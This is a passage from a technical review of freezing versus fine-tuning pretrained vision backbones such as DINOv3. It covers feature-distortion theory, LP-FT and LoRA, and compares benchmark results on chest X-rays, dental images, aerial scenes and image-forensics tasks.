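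For networks of realistic size, the guarantee is very weak. ViT-L has 1,024 features, so √k is 32. If the head starts at zero and the inputs have unit scale, the guaranteed error is below 1/32, or about 0.03. The guarantee disappears once ε exceeds that value, while two backbones with nothing in common are 1.41 apart on the same scale. The theorem also guarantees error in only some direction outside the training data, so a backbone fine-tuned on dry roads might handle snow well and fail on something else. Kumar's team conjectures that the error occurs in every such direction.

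The theorem's feature error ε is the distance between the pretrained features and the ideal features for one particular task, so it measures task fit rather than generality. Kumar and colleagues link it to general pretraining by arguing that a backbone pretrained on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is likely to have features that suit both. They expect the advantage of preserving features to grow as pretraining improves. That seems plausible for street scenes, but if a very general backbone has poor features for X-rays, ε is large and the theorem gives no reason to keep them.

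### Ten distribution shifts

Kumar's comparison on ten distribution shifts tests whether real networks behave this way. Most of the backbones were ResNet-50s, a convolutional design that predates vision transformers. They were pretrained with either MoCo, a self-supervised method, or CLIP, which learns from paired images and text. The team chose the training settings using only in-distribution images.

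On average, fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing on familiar data (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate on unfamiliar data. The table shows the results on unfamiliar data for six of the ten shifts and includes LP-FT, a two-stage method explained below.

| Training data and unfamiliar test data | Fine-tuned | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: sketches, then photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
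| Living-17: some kinds of bear and other animals, then different kinds | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Entity-30: the same idea with broader categories | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Satellite images: North America, then Africa and Europe | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, then STL | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Average of all ten | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |

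The probe did better on eight of the ten datasets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which their creators built to closely resemble the original datasets. This fits the theory, which requires a large shift.

The average gap of about seven points comes mostly from three datasets. The probe led by 24 points on DomainNet and by about 18 on each of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but by an average of only 1.2 points on the other seven. On DomainNet, the probe also won on familiar sketches, by 89.4% to 84.5%, so distribution shift does not fully explain fine-tuning's loss there. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the probe's lead on familiar sketches may be due to the small training set. Four of the ten tests use the same ImageNet training run, so they are not independent. For a new task, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its average size.

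Kumar and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning loses accuracy simply because it overfits in its later stages, in which case stopping at the right moment should recover the loss. To give each method the best possible chance, they chose its stopping point and learning rate using the unfamiliar test data. Fine-tuning rose only to 61.3%, still below the probe's 67.1%.

The result on Living-17 reversed when the study used a weaker backbone, from MoCo's first version, which is about 10% less accurate on ImageNet than the one in the main tests. Fine-tuning scored 71% on the unfamiliar animals and the probe scored 66%. As in the worked example, fine-tuning went from helping to hurting as the starting features improved. This is the study's closest test of the claim at issue, and the result supports the claim, but it compares only two backbones.

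### How far the features moved

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the accuracy loss. Kumar's team measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of each Living-17 image and found an average distance of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The difference is well outside the measurement error and is in the direction the theory predicts. But features in unseen directions don't move at all in the linear model, while the features of unfamiliar images in the real network moved about 89% as far as those of familiar ones.

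Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, offer a way to understand this. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is an approximation for small training steps that treats a network's output as linear in its weights. Under it, the change in the features of an input x after one pass of training is

φ_FT(x) − φ₀(x) = η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) V₀ᵀ δᵢ

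where η is the learning rate, V₀ the starting head and δᵢ the error in the prediction for training input xᵢ. The kernel Θ(x, xᵢ) expresses how much a step on xᵢ moves the features of x. In a linear backbone it depends only on xᵀxᵢ, which is zero at right angles, and Tomihari and Sato recover Kumar's result from it. In a deep network, two images that look very different still pass through many of the same weights, so Θ need not be zero. Fine-tuning on dry roads will probably change the features of snowy ones as well, in ways that the linear theory can't predict.

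Distance alone also doesn't show that features have become less useful. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (2024) examines networks fine-tuned on only some of the classes they were originally trained on. Their accuracy on the absent classes drops because of the head, even though the features improve. When images are instead assigned to the class whose average feature vector is nearest, without using the head, accuracy on the absent classes is higher after fine-tuning than before.

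That experiment doesn't overturn the earlier result, because it concerns missing classes, whereas Kumar's tests keep the classes and change the images. But it means a drop in accuracy after fine-tuning isn't enough to show that the features were damaged. The road team could check by fitting a new head to a few labelled snow images on both the original and the fine-tuned backbone. If the fine-tuned backbone does as well as the original, the old head was the problem, and replacing it takes much less compute than repeating the fine-tuning.

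The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects how well a fine-tuned model performs on unfamiliar data. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) compares fine-tuning methods on seven models and five distribution shifts. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averaged 71.9% accuracy on unfamiliar data, and AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, averaged 76.0%. Freezing the embedding layer, which turns image patches into vectors, raised SGD's average to 76.7%. That layer holds only 0.7% of the weights in a base-size vision transformer, and the two-layer theory does not predict that so small a part of the network would account for almost five points. The results also suggest that some of the damage attributed to fine-tuning in general comes from particular fine-tuning methods.

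### Training the head first

The guaranteed error in the theorem grows with the initial head error φ, so fine-tuning should do less harm if it begins with a good head. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe first and then fine-tuned the whole network, a method called LP-FT. They prove that with perfect features LP-FT has no error on unfamiliar data, while fine-tuning from a random head always has some, but they don't prove this for imperfect features.

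Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) averaged 85.7% accuracy on familiar data and 68.9% on unfamiliar data, better than either method alone on both. On Living-17, it changed the features nearly 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. Some recent experiments on newer backbones use similar two-stage training. Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks is another way to limit the trade-off between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data.

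The worked example shows why this helps and where it can fail. The table gives the prediction on the test input for different starting values of the head. The correct answer is 1.

| Head when fine-tuning begins | With perfect features | With poor features |
|---|---|---|
| 0, untrained | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 1, partly trained | 0.80 | 1.24 |
| Fully trained (1.41 or 5) | 1.00 | 4.90 |

With a fully trained head, the training error is already zero, so the second stage changes no weights and LP-FT preserves the features whether they are good or bad. Real probes seldom fit their training data perfectly, so the second stage still has some error to reduce. That may be why LP-FT improved on the probe in Kumar's tests.

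Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, start from the assumption that the pretrained features are not ideal and some change is desirable. They show that the average change in the features is at most a constant times the average of

‖e_y − p₀‖

where p₀ holds the predicted probabilities when fine-tuning begins, and e_y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. They call this average the initial energy. With two classes, a prediction of 90% for the correct class gives 0.14, and a prediction of 50% gives 0.71. Training the head for longer lowers the energy and so restrains the backbone. Ren's team describes the bound as loose, but its practical use is simple, since the length of the probing stage controls how much the features can change.

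When a network pretrained on ImageNet was adapted to STL, stopping the probe before it converged gave better validation accuracy than either no probing or full probing. Because this accuracy was measured on familiar data, it doesn't show that the same stopping point would be best after a distribution shift. A team that needs a model to work in snow would need some snow images to choose a stopping point.

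In a small experiment on handwritten digits, Ren and colleagues also swapped heads between networks that had probing stages of different lengths before fine-tuning. Heads were largely interchangeable among backbones with long probing stages, but heads from other runs did poorly on backbones with little or no probing. A car that runs several heads on one backbone could have the same problem if engineers fine-tune the backbone for one task without retraining the other heads.

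Tomihari and Sato give another reason why LP-FT changes the features so little. Probing makes the head's weights much larger. In one of their text-classification tests, the head's overall size grew from 0.78 to 31. Doubling the head's size doubles how fast the features move but quadruples the effect of that movement on the output, so the network reaches the right answer after a smaller change to its features.

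A larger head can also make the network overconfident. In the same test, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 64 percentage points for LP-FT and 53 for ordinary fine-tuning, though the average gaps were nearly the same. Temperature scaling, which divides the output scores by a constant chosen on validation data, reduced the largest gaps to 14 and 26 points, respectively. All of these experiments used a language model, and the analysis covers only one pass through the data, so the effect and the correction may not carry over to vision.

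Tomihari and Sato also prove that, in the linear model, LoRA changes the network in roughly the same way as full fine-tuning, scaled by a constant that depends on LoRA's settings. So if LoRA protects the features, it probably does so by changing them less, not through its low rank.

Preserving the features also does not determine which of them the head uses. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) argues that limiting distortion is not enough, because networks tend to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. If nearly every pedestrian in the road team's data stands on a pavement, the head may learn to detect pavement, even with a perfectly preserved backbone. The paper proposes versions of LP-FT that push the network to use more complex features as well.

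### When the backbone lacks a feature

Kumar's theory covers backbones that already have the features the task needs. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a backbone that lacks one necessary feature, which is closer to the X-ray case. In its model, the correct answer is a sum of m + 1 features, each zero until the input passes a threshold. The pretrained backbone has exactly learned m of these features and has one nearly blank unit.

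A linear probe can't succeed here because no combination of the existing features replaces the missing one. LP-FT can learn the missing feature but disturbs the others. During probing, the head compensates for the missing feature by giving the existing features the wrong weights. Once fine-tuning begins to learn the missing feature, those weights have to change again, and the good features drift too because the backbone is learning at the same speed as the head.

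Boursier and Flammarion analyse a remedy in which the head learns much faster than the backbone. They prove that, in the limit, the blank unit learns the missing feature while the other units stay in place. The number of training examples this requires grows with the size of the input but not with m, whereas learning everything from scratch would take at least m times as many. The proof assumes that the features are at right angles to one another and that the input has many more dimensions than there are features.

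A small simulation compared fine-tuning methods using 20 existing features, 500 input dimensions and 4,000 examples. It measured damage by fitting a new head to the original pretraining task, so that faults in the old head would not count as damage to the features. LP-FT did well at first but ended with about as much damage as full fine-tuning. Training the head quickly and the backbone slowly caused almost no damage, and a penalty for moving the backbone away from its starting weights also kept damage low. Both methods needed many more passes through the data.

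Kumar and colleagues found the opposite on Living-17, where LP-FT did better than using a higher learning rate for the head or adding a penalty. The task may explain the difference. Living-17's images come from ImageNet, a standard pretraining dataset, so the backbone probably already had most of the features it needed. The simulation also trains and tests on the same kind of data, with enough examples to cover every input direction. The damage in the simulation therefore comes from overfitting to limited data, not from the unseen directions in Kumar's theorem.

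A slow backbone is a disadvantage when existing features need correction. In the two-dimensional example, when the head learns 100 times faster than the backbone, the model predicts 0.98 with the perfect features but 2.8 with the poor ones. Boursier and Flammarion acknowledge that the penalty can similarly hold back small but necessary changes to the pretrained weights.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, show that the outcome also depends on the scale of the weights. In their model, each input coordinate has its own coefficient, and many sets of coefficients fit the fine-tuning data equally well. Training selects the set with the lowest value of a certain penalty. At one extreme, the penalty is

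Σ β_FT² / |β_PT|

where β_PT is a coordinate's coefficient after pretraining and β_FT its coefficient after fine-tuning. A new coefficient of 1 costs 0.5 if the old one was 2, but 10 if the old one was 0.1, so fine-tuning strongly prefers features that pretraining already used. At another extreme, the penalty ignores pretraining and favours solutions with few active features. Anguita's team proves that no setting gives both preferences in full.

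The size of a network's weights before pretraining partly determines where it falls between these extremes, and someone who downloads a backbone can't change that. Two backbones that score equally well when frozen could therefore respond differently to fine-tuning. The user can control the size of the head, however. When the team pretrained a ResNet on 98 classes of small photographs and fine-tuned it on two others, shrinking the head beforehand improved accuracy at intermediate amounts of data. But Tomihari and Sato found that a large head protects the features, so the head size that best preserves a backbone may not give the best accuracy on familiar data.

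The closest theoretical support for a link between more pretraining and more harm comes from language models. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) analyzes another two-layer linear network, which learns features one after another as pretraining continues, and links longer pretraining to harder fine-tuning. This idea is relevant to DINOv3, whose pretraining was unusually long, but a result about language models is weak evidence for a vision backbone with a different training signal. Kumar's experiments used encoders older than DINOv2. The claim that the harm grows as vision backbones improve is therefore still a prediction, and testing it requires comparing fine-tuned and frozen versions of the newer backbones under the same conditions.

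## Experiments that compare frozen and fine-tuned backbones

Researchers have tested DINOv3 on images that differ considerably from everyday photographs, including X-rays, steel surfaces, aerial views and doctored pictures. In comparisons on familiar data, full fine-tuning usually scored higher than a frozen backbone, sometimes by more than ten points. In a few cases it scored lower, and in one study it failed outright. The learning rate, image resolution or head is often a simpler explanation for these poor results than the generality of the backbone, which doesn't correlate clearly with them.

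### Distance from the pretraining images

In *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection*, Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backbone pretrained on photographs needs more adaptation when the new images look less like photographs. They used two versions of ConvNeXt-T, a small convolutional network. One was pretrained to classify labelled ImageNet photographs, and the other was distilled from a much larger DINOv3 model. They attached a standard segmentation or detection head to each version and trained the head on each of four datasets, with the backbone either frozen or fully fine-tuned.

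| Dataset and score | ImageNet labels, frozen | ImageNet labels, fine-tuned | DINOv3, frozen | DINOv3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel surfaces, mIoU | 62.0 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 64.0 |
| Rubber rings, mIoU | 73.3 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 75.6 |
| Aircraft seen from above, mask mAP | 72.9 | 82.9 | 70.4 | 84.5 |
| X-rays of metal castings, box mAP | 21.3 | 29.7 | 7.9 | 27.8 |

On the three sets of photographs, frozen DINOv3 had no clear advantage over the older ImageNet pretraining, but after full fine-tuning it did better on all three. On the X-rays, frozen DINOv3 found few of the defects. Fine-tuning raised its score by 20 points, the largest gain in the study, but it still scored lower than the ImageNet version.

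Gharbage's team ran each experiment once, without adjusting the settings to the dataset. The rubber-ring scores come from only 39 validation images, so DINOv3's lead of 2.3 points there could disappear in a second run. The 13-point gap between the two frozen backbones on X-rays is less likely to disappear, but it may reflect a weakness of this particular student model. Gharbage and colleagues suggest that features distilled from a transformer may be partly incompatible with how a convolutional network processes images. If so, a DINOv3 transformer might have done better.

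Another study shows that DINOv3 can work on X-rays. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025) used 816,183 chest X-rays from seven datasets, six of adults and one of children. They fine-tuned a ViT-B and a larger ConvNeXt, ConvNeXt-B, to recognise conditions such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart. They measured AUROC, the percentage chance that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random one without it, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. At 512 × 512 pixels, the fine-tuned DINOv3 ConvNeXt-B beat the version pretrained on ImageNet labels on all six adult datasets, by 0.1 to 0.9 points.

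The castings dataset has 706 training images, while the adult chest datasets have between 15,000 and about 153,000. With that many labels, fine-tuning can probably correct for poor initial weights. The chest study also used a larger network and an easier task, labeling the whole image instead of drawing a box around each defect, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the number of labels alone.

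Freezing was a poor option for chest X-rays even when labels were plentiful. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues froze DINOv3, which has 7 billion weights, and trained a head of about 2 million weights on its features. At 512 pixels, the frozen model scored about 3 to 5 points below the best fine-tuned network. On ChestX-ray14, a large American dataset, it scored 77.7 and the best fine-tuned network scored 82.3, although the fine-tuned networks had about one-eightieth as many weights.

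This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the frozen and fine-tuned backbones are different networks and the team picked the best of five fine-tuned ones for each dataset. However, the difference in size should have favoured the frozen model. The result supports the earlier suspicion that features learned from photographs lack information a radiologist needs, or at least that a small head can't extract it. The head used a single vector per image, and one that used the dense features might have found more of the small abnormalities.

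Dental images can test the role of distance more closely, because dentists use both X-rays and ordinary photographs of the mouth. *DinoDental* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen, fully fine-tuned and LoRA versions of DINOv3 on both. The table gives ViT-L's average precision for bounding boxes around problems such as caries.

| Dataset | Kind of image | Frozen | Fully fine-tuned | LoRA |
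|---|---|---|---|---|
| DENTEX | X-ray | 30.4 | 34.4 | 35.4 |
| ADCD | X-ray | 18.8 | 19.0 | 20.1 |
| CariesXrays | X-ray | 41.6 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| OralXrays-9 | X-ray | 62.8 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| DentalAI | Photograph | 32.9 | 36.7 | 37.2 |
| AlphaDent | Photograph | 26.7 | 26.5 | 27.5 |

The benefit of full fine-tuning depended more on the task than on how much the images differed from photographs. Fine-tuning added between 0.2 and 4.0 points on the X-rays, while on the two sets of photographs it added 3.8 points to one score and lowered the other by 0.2. When the same backbone segmented dental X-rays, fine-tuning added half a point for periodontitis, where the frozen model already scored 95.9 mIoU, and 5.6 points for caries, where the frozen model scored 73.1.

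Full fine-tuning did worse than freezing in only a few cases, one of which was the AlphaDent photographs. Average precision for the outlines of the problem areas fell from 26.5 with freezing to 25.3 with full fine-tuning, a larger drop than for the boxes. The outline score on ADCD also fell, from 19.3 to 18.8. Tang and colleagues suggest that the cause is overfitting on small datasets. They report one score per setting without error bars, so differences this small may be due to chance.

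Aerial images differ greatly from everyday photographs in viewpoint but not in colour or texture. In *DINO Soars*, Faulkenberry and Prasad (2026) tested how well DINOv3 performs on them with no aerial training images. They used a version of DINOv3 with a text encoder, which lets a user type the name of a class and get a map of how closely each image patch matches it. They added a network that cleans up these maps and trained the system on ordinary photographs, using 41 classes that are also relevant to aerial images.

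On Potsdam, a set of aerial city images, the new system scored 66.8 mIoU, up from 27.0 with the original text-matching method. A rival system trained on unlabelled aerial images scored 52.0. The new system did worse on rural scenes, where it mistook one crop for bare ground. On OpenEarthMap, when the score included a background class, it scored 35.5 and the same rival scored 39.8. Faulkenberry and Prasad cite a related result from DINOv3's developers, in which the ordinary model beat a version pretrained on satellite images in five of six segmentation tasks.

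The choice of photographs mattered a great deal. When the two researchers trained the same system on random selections of classes, it averaged 4.8 on Potsdam, far below the 27.0 it would have scored with no further training. It is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from the backbone and how much from the added network, but the result shows that further training on the wrong data can make a system perform worse.

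These results also show that knowing images are aerial isn't enough to decide whether to freeze the backbone. Scores on the city scenes were respectable without any aerial training, while the score on Gharbage's aircraft task rose 14 points when the team unfroze the backbone. The city task involves marking areas as buildings or trees, whereas the aircraft task involves outlining every aircraft on a runway and identifying its type.

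### The head and the resolution

A frozen backbone's performance depends heavily on its head, and the head varies a lot between experiments. Tang's team used the OralXrays-9 images for two tasks. For detection, the frozen ViT-L had a head and connecting layers with about 20 million trained weights, and fine-tuning the backbone added 3 points. For identifying which problems appear anywhere in an image, it had a linear classifier with about 14,000 weights, and fine-tuning raised mean average precision from 80.2 to 95.5. The two scores aren't on the same scale, but the contrast suggests that a large head can provide part of the improvement that fine-tuning would otherwise provide.

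Sometimes the frozen baseline is weak. Another of Tang's tests was to identify whether a patient's lower wisdom teeth were present on the left, the right, both sides or neither. Frozen backbones of three sizes all got between 76.9% and 78.0% right, and full fine-tuning raised ViT-L to 91.7%. Since a backbone with about 300 million weights did no better than one with 21 million, the linear classifier was probably the bottleneck. It used the global feature, and training for agreement between crops does little to make that feature encode which side of the jaw a tooth is on. A head that used the dense features might have closed much of the gap with the backbone still frozen.

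Image resolution can also matter more than fine-tuning. With a frozen ViT-S, Tang and colleagues segmented impacted teeth at 76.4 mIoU on 512-pixel images and 86.7 on 1,024-pixel images. Fine-tuning the backbone then raised the score to 87.9. In caries detection, the small model's score rose from 10.8 at 512 pixels to 38.2 at 1,280. An early lesion may cover only a few pixels, and at low resolution it can be lost within a single patch. Anyone who compared a frozen backbone at low resolution with a fine-tuned one at high resolution would credit fine-tuning with a gain that came mostly from the higher resolution.

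Higher resolution did not always help. The segmentation score for impacted teeth fell back to 85.3 at 1,280 pixels. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found that going from 512 to 1,024 pixels lowered a fine-tuned DINOv2 ViT-B from 80.0 to 73.4 on ChestX-ray14, while DINOv3 lost only 0.4 points (by the study's own rounding), perhaps because its developers had trained it to handle large images. But the team also cut the batch size from 64 to 16 at the higher resolution and kept the same learning rate, which made each update noisier. DINOv2's drop may reflect an unstable training run and have little to do with resolution.

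### Few labels and wrong labels

The most severe failure of full fine-tuning comes from image forensics. In *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained DINOv3 to mark the altered parts of a photograph, such as an object pasted in from another picture. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, first on 5,123 images from one collection, CASIAv2, and then on a mix of four collections with more than ten times as many images.

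The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of altered pixels the model finds with the share of its flagged pixels that are altered. A perfect score is 1. The LoRA results are for rank 64.

| Backbone | Full, 5,123 images | LoRA, 5,123 images | Full, larger mix | LoRA, larger mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.221 | 0.502 | 0.630 | 0.712 |
| ViT-B | 0.110 | 0.613 | 0.726 | 0.780 |
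| ViT-L | 0.681 | 0.774 | 0.826 | 0.837 |

The two halves of the table average over slightly different test sets, so only comparisons within each half are exact. With the larger mix, LoRA led by 1 to 8 points. With 5,123 images, full fine-tuning collapsed for the two smaller backbones. ViT-L did better but still scored 9 points below LoRA.

Yu and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning overwrites useful features when labels are scarce. But the largest model did best, with 309 million weights to adjust against 22 million for ViT-S, and it should have been harmed most if the problem were too many free weights for too few labels. The fine-tuned ViT-B also scored only 0.078 on CASIAv1, the test set most like its training images. An overfitted model should at least do well there, so this one seems never to have learned the task.

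Unstable training is a more likely cause, and Yu's team reports that the smaller models trained unstably and peaked early. The paper gives a single learning rate, 0.0003, for every method and model size. That is high for pretrained weights, and 30 times the rate Tayebi Arasteh's team used. Training with LoRA also went poorly at rank 32, where ViT-B fell to 0.350, below the smaller ViT-S. The experiment shows that full fine-tuning on a few thousand images can fail badly when the settings are poorly chosen. It's weak evidence that full fine-tuning generally fails when labels are few, particularly since Gharbage's team got its best rubber-ring score by fully fine-tuning on just 158 images.

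Wrong labels are a separate problem that a stronger backbone may make worse. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues corrupted the labels of 15,000 Vietnamese chest X-rays before fully fine-tuning ViT-B on them. At a noise level of 40%, they flipped 40% of the positive labels (condition present) and 10% of the negative labels (condition absent). The test labels stayed correct.

| Pretraining | Correct labels | 40% noise | Loss |
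|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 86.4 | 80.7 | 5.6 |
| DINOv2 | 89.0 | 80.3 | 8.7 |
| DINOv3 | 90.3 | 77.9 | 12.4 |

DINOv3 had the highest score at the start and the lowest at the end, and it had already lost 5.6 points at 10% noise. Losses varied widely between medical conditions. For atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, DINOv3 lost 33.9 points, DINOv2 lost 18.5 and the ImageNet-pretrained backbone lost 1.2.

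One possible explanation is that a backbone with richer features can fit wrong labels more easily. The experiment used one dataset and didn't include a frozen backbone, whose head could have learned the wrong labels too. Real labelling errors are also less random than those in the experiment. Fine-tuned DINOv3 still did better than the alternatives at 512 pixels on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two datasets whose labels were extracted from radiologists' reports by software. A team that labels its data automatically still has reason to check a sample by hand before fine-tuning, and to look at each condition separately.

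### LoRA and the learning rate

The three studies that compared LoRA with full fine-tuning had conflicting results. Yu's team found LoRA better at every backbone size, Tang's found the two methods about equal or LoRA slightly ahead, and Tayebi Arasteh's found LoRA worse in every case. If LoRA's low rank protected good features in general, the results should be more consistent.

One possible explanation is that the three studies, which all used the AdamW optimiser, set very different learning rates for the backbone during full fine-tuning.

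| Study | Backbone's learning rate in full fine-tuning | LoRA compared with full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues) | 0.00001 | 1.3 to 5.1 points worse |
| Dental segmentation (Tang and colleagues) | 0.00003 | From 0.6 points worse to 0.3 better |
| Image forensics (Yu and colleagues) | 0.0003 | 1 to 50 points better |

Across the three studies, full fine-tuning looks better the smaller its steps were. Three studies with different tasks, scores and batch sizes can't establish this pattern, but it fits the view from the mathematical work that LoRA helps mainly by changing the features less. A lower learning rate for the backbone would have a similar effect.

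The chest study probably underestimates LoRA. The team tried several learning rates for full fine-tuning and chose the one that trained most stably, but it fixed LoRA's settings in advance, with a learning rate ten times higher and a batch half the size. In the ViT, it applied LoRA to only some of the attention matrices. On ChestX-ray14, the DINOv3 ViT-B with LoRA scored about 76.2, lower than the frozen 7-billion-parameter model. Better settings might have recovered several points. Chest X-rays may also need larger changes to the features than LoRA allows, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

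Tang's segmentation results are the fairest of the three to both methods, because full fine-tuning used a learning rate for the backbone that was a tenth of the head's. With ViT-L, LoRA matched full fine-tuning while training 9 million weights instead of 309 million. LoRA therefore suits a company with many inspection tasks, which can store a single backbone and, for each task, a small set of added weights, but the system still has to run the backbone once per task.

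In its own comparison, the road team should try several learning rates for each method before deciding which is better. Otherwise, it may be comparing a well-tuned method with a badly tuned one.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar images

Most of the scores so far are for test images from the same source as the training images. The distortion theory predicts that fine-tuning does its harm on images from other sources, and the forensics study provides a test of this. Yu and colleagues trained ViT-L on CASIAv2 alone and tested it on five collections: CASIAv1, which resembles the training images, and four from other sources.

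| Test set | Fully fine-tuned ViT-L | ViT-L with LoRA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASIAv1 | 0.852 | 0.873 | 0.021 |
| Columbia | 0.842 | 0.915 | 0.073 |
| NIST16 | 0.532 | 0.621 | 0.089 |
| Coverage | 0.679 | 0.820 | 0.141 |
| IMD2020 | 0.499 | 0.641 | 0.142 |

The two methods were only 2 points apart on CASIAv1, the familiar collection, but full fine-tuning trailed by 7 to 14 points on the unfamiliar ones. Someone who tested only on CASIAv1 would have missed most of this loss. Unlike the smaller models, this one had clearly learned the task, so a failed training run can't explain the pattern. We would expect these results if full fine-tuning had distorted the features.

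For each model, the team reported the checkpoint with the highest average score on the test sets. This inflates both methods' scores, and it should have reduced the damage to the fully fine-tuned model from training for too long. LoRA generalised better than full fine-tuning at this learning rate, but the comparison did not include a frozen backbone, so it does not show whether either method generalised better than the original features. It also does not show whether a gentler form of full fine-tuning would have closed the gap.

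The medical evidence is more reassuring. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained models on X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, which come from other American institutions. At 512 pixels, the models scored 0.9 to 2.7 points lower on the external data than on the internal data. Better pretraining still gave higher scores after full fine-tuning. On ChestX-ray14, ViT-B scored 76.7 with ImageNet pretraining, 77.3 with DINOv2 and 78.0 with DINOv3.

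The shift was mild because all the images were adult chest X-rays taken from the front or back, and the team adjusted their contrast in the same way. The team also fine-tuned every model in the external test. Without a frozen model for comparison, a small drop could mean that fine-tuning preserved the backbone's robustness or that there was little robustness to lose on such a similar dataset.

### DINOv2 and DINOv3 on the same task

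The chest study is also a good independent comparison of the two newer generations, because it fine-tuned both in the same way. The table gives AUROC for ViT-B.

| Dataset | DINOv2, 224 pixels | DINOv3, 224 pixels | DINOv2, 512 pixels | DINOv3, 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 89.2 | 90.2 | 89.1 | 90.3 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 80.0 | 81.3 |
| PadChest | 88.0 | 87.4 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
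| CheXpert | 80.3 | 80.0 | 81.4 | 81.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 80.9 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| UKA-CXR | 88.1 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 88.5 |
| Pedi-CXR (children) | 73.4 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 73.9 |

At the usual 224 pixels, DINOv3 was ahead on only one dataset. At 512 pixels, it led on all six adult datasets, by 0.4 to 1.3 points. Across the study's models, the higher resolution helped most with small spots and findings that depend on a sharp boundary, and made little difference for large structures such as the heart. That fits DINOv3's emphasis on dense features, which are more useful when the image contains more detail.

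The children's X-rays didn't follow this pattern. At 512 pixels, all five fine-tuned networks scored within half a point of one another, with no statistically significant differences. The dataset is small, with 7,728 training images and three labels, none of which depends on tiny details the way a lung nodule label does. The frozen 7-billion-parameter model still scored 4.7 points below the best of the five, so fine-tuning mattered even though the choice of pretrained network made little difference.

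These differences are small compared with others in the study. On ChestX-ray14 at 512 pixels, replacing ViT-B with ConvNeXt-B, both pretrained on ImageNet, added 2.0 points, and replacing ViT-B's ImageNet pretraining with DINOv3 added 1.8. The study's error ranges come from resampling the test images and don't cover variation between training runs, so a lead of half a point may not recur if the models are retrained.

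Tang and colleagues compared DINOv2 and DINOv3 on the same dental tasks and found that neither was better on all of them. On the two sets of mouth photographs, each tested with three backbone sizes, DINOv3 located problems more accurately in five of the six comparisons. DINOv2 had the higher mean average precision in all six when the task was only to list which problems appeared in each photograph, scoring 72.2 against 66.2 with ViT-L on AlphaDent.

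One would expect this trade-off from a training method that places more emphasis on preserving dense features. Results also varied with model size. On caries segmentation in X-rays, DINOv2 was better for ViT-S and ViT-B, and DINOv3 was better for ViT-L. In the developers' own tracking tests, DINOv3's smallest model also performed slightly worse than its predecessor. A newer backbone is therefore a reasonable default at large sizes and for dense tasks, but DINOv2 is worth including in the comparison for small models or whole-image labels.

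Older kinds of network can also perform better. On CariesXrays, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet labels scored 46.8 for box detection, compared with 43.3 for the fine-tuned DINOv3 ViT-L. Caries on these X-rays are small and faint, and Tang and colleagues suggest that a convolutional network's focus on local detail helps detect them. ResNet-50 also has far fewer weights, which matters for a device in a clinic or a car.

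### Whether generality predicts the outcome

Gharbage's results contradict the first half of the claim, that fine-tuning helps less when the representation is more general. DINOv3 gained more from fine-tuning than the other backbone on every dataset, even though it is the more general of the two by the usual measure, frozen performance on photographs.

| Dataset | Gain with ImageNet labels | Gain with DINOv3 |
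|---|---|---|
| Steel surfaces | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Rubber rings | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Aircraft | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| X-rays of castings | 8.4 | 20.0 |

How well the frozen features suited each task explains these numbers better. DINOv3's frozen features suited the castings very badly, so fine-tuning had much room to improve the score. On the steel surfaces, both backbones started close to the best score that either reached, and neither gained much. The rubber ring results are harder to explain this way, because the two frozen scores were only a point apart, yet only one backbone improved. DINOv3 may have useful features for the rings that the head can use only after some fine-tuning of the backbone.

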